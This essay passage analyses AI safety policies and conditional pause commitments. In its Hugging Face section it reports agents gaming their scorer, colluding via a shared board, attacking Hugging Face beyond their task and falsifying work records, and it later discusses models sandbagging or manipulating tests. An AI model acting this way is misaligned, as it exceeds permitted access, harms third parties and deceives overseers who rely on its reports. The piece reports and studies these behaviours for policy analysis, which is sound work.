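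4. A list of dangers therefore leaves some risk that only a general slowdown can reduce.

### How good the lists have been

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has thresholds for four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The others are AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. The policy has no threshold for hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to limit access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. A developer can therefore respond to a danger missing from its list, but this policy didn't require Anthropic to do so.

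Companies also change their lists, sometimes in opposite directions. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but a 2024 revision made it only a reason for further testing. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

Still, it's hard to find a serious AI danger that took everyone by surprise. As with hacking, people mostly named the danger years ahead but misjudged when it would arrive and what it would look like. The second step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form, because the names are too vague to act on. For example, developers can't tell from the term "loss of control" what to filter out of a training set.

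Amodei links this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until they are also hard to manage. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that detailed rules would probably miss the most important risks, so it supported disclosure first. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside tests in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with a government power to block models that failed. He would have limited that power to these four areas to prevent arbitrary decisions, so the government could not have used it against a fifth danger. His November proposal, which Lifland quotes, would let the government block releases, training or internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. That wording covers unlisted dangers but gives officials more discretion.

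The word "only" in the last step is too strong, because better security for model weights and closer monitoring of AI agents also protect against dangers nobody has thought of. A slowdown by itself merely postpones an unknown danger. Amodei says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. On this view a slowdown also needs a list of dangers, because somebody has to name a problem to work on before the time can be used well.

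I find this reply convincing for a long pause that begins before there is any sign of trouble.

Slowing AI as a whole can protect people from a danger that was on no list when the slowdown began, provided that a warning appears and somebody investigates it. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a danger first appears in a minor incident. The catastrophic version is six months away at the normal pace of AI progress, and people need nine months to understand the fault and fix it. At that pace, they are exposed for three months. At half speed, the catastrophic version arrives after 12 months, three months after the fix is ready.

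### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 accident is a real example of such a warning. The company was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could build exploits, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes what followed mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

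METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the days around the attack on Hugging Face. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw an agent had to exploit could not be exploited. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a software repository they all used. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

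OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR instead found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the simple cheat would have succeeded.

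Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. The agents also found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small examples of this.

Less cyber skill would probably have prevented the break-in, but not the cheating, since the message board required only the permissions that agents needed to install software. It's unclear how much less skill would have been enough. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, so a test of single agents would have underestimated what the group could do. Safeguards that restrict what customers can do with a released model would not have applied to an internal prototype.

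Slower general progress would have postponed the incident, but models of this ability would probably have done the same thing a year later if given the same faulty tasks and shared repository. A slowdown matters more for future dangers. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. At half the rate of progress, that would become 12 to 24 months. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards.

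Better alignment would have dealt with the cause, because an agent that reports an impossible task has no reason to attack anyone. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months earlier, publicly known cheating typically involved single agents that edited tests or opened answer files. She was alarmed by how much more the agents now cooperated, planned and hid what they were doing. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Removing a subject from the training data would do little about such tendencies, and no developer had a reliable way to train them out. Finding one takes time, which is an argument for slowing down.

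A reader of Cotra's post also suggested an easier remedy, asking why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. That would probably have prevented this attack, though it wouldn't work for agents that need the internet. The incident supports the claim that some dangers come from a model's tendencies, but not the claim that only a general slowdown can reduce them, because investigators were afterward able to identify several fixable faults.

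METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across the major AI companies. It now wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. This seems the best available way to add the next danger to a list before it becomes serious.

### Commitments that depend on tests

A *conditional commitment* combines the two approaches. A developer watches for particular dangers, but promises to stop more broadly if one appears before it is ready. The mechanism has four parts:

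- *Threshold.* The developer describes a capability that would be dangerous, such as replacing its own research staff.
- *Test.* It checks whether a model has the capability or is close to it.
- *Safeguard.* If so, the developer adds protection, such as classifiers that block requests or stronger security for the weights.
- *Pause.* If the protection isn't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or stops developing it.

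With a pause triggered by tests, the developer has to slow down only when the danger appears. However, this works only if the threshold describes the right danger, the test detects it in time, and the developer keeps its promise.

Anthropic has made its promise to pause much weaker. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 version replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing a biological threshold still calls for safeguards, but no longer triggers a specific commitment to delay.

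| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until the protection of Anthropic's own highly capable models is at least as good |
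| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the most likely situation in a race. The policy also says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves those decisions to the company's judgement at the time.

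Anthropic says it made the change because a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe by letting the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could just as easily have raised it in 2023, when it made the original promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the old text was clearly unconditional and that Anthropic's employees had never described it otherwise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any company's safety promises.

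OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a more explicit rule for halting development. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

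Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking extra precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under the February 2025 revision, the response "may involve" a pause. The September 2025 version requires a safety review before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold, and extends such reviews to some large internal deployments.

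The companies also set very different thresholds. For AI research, Anthropic's can be met when progress doubles. OpenAI's Critical level, by one of its definitions, requires a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a doubling, which is far below OpenAI's threshold.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

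On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this version of the filing with two earlier ones. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

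The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

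Counting expectations about future models is sensible, because a company that waits for the trend to show up in finished models has already done the research that produced them. But it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's public assessment, and the filing doesn't specify which future models the company means. The day before, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because the earlier one concerned only that model and the later one concerned the company's direction.

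Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy calls for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests, and outside review of its risk reports. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had finished one related task in October. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the results of its public bug bounties.

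Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait before using new models for research. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company had also paused model launches and might postpone the training run further. Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The written commitments probably didn't require the delay, because the leading American companies were so close together that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would catch up soon.

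Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a sham, an employee would probably expose it after such a public statement.

### Where the mechanism can fail

A pause that waits for a test may start too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a perfect test of whether a model is safe to release would miss the risk that somebody steals the model, or the methods behind it, before release. The Hugging Face incident supports his objection to watching only releases, since the main model involved was never meant for release. Westover also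 argues that a sacrifice made now shows rivals that a company is serious in a way that a promise to stop later doesn't, and that relying on such a promise may leave too little time for an international agreement. He would limit the use of AI in AI research immediately, while developing better ways to assess risk.

Carlsmith also points out that an agreement between countries to halt progress, which he calls "red-lighting", is easier to arrange than "green-lighting", in which an international body decides that the next step is safe. Ending a conditional pause could require such a decision, and to make it, the body might need to see algorithms that governments and companies want to keep secret.

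Another problem is saturated tests, such as those in biology on which models already outscore the experts. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in 2024 in favour of an overall argument that a model is far enough from danger, partly because the science wasn't good enough to determine how large a safety margin should be. An overall argument can use more kinds of evidence, but it's easier to adjust to fit a preferred conclusion. The threshold for AI research has also been hard to define. Since July 2026 it doesn't count as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

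Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour. The agents in the OpenAI incident studied their scorer at length and tampered with records that people might later read, to look more successful than they were. This would have made OpenAI overestimate their hacking skill, which is a relatively harmless error because it leads to more caution. A model trying to avoid a restriction would instead fail on purpose, and the same techniques could help it hide this. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

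Westover adds that if a bad result leads to a pause, companies have less reason to run revealing tests. They may also stop releasing their best models, leaving the public with a false idea of what AI can do.

Finally, the developer usually decides whether it has passed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final judgement on a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if its argument relies heavily on risks that other companies are creating anyway. Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, but the company doesn't have to follow their findings.

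Outside review has already cast doubt on a company's public account at least once. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought the public text understated the speedup. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

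But METR could see those figures only because Anthropic let it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR was satisfied with the access it got, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Still, it acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about what to write. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.
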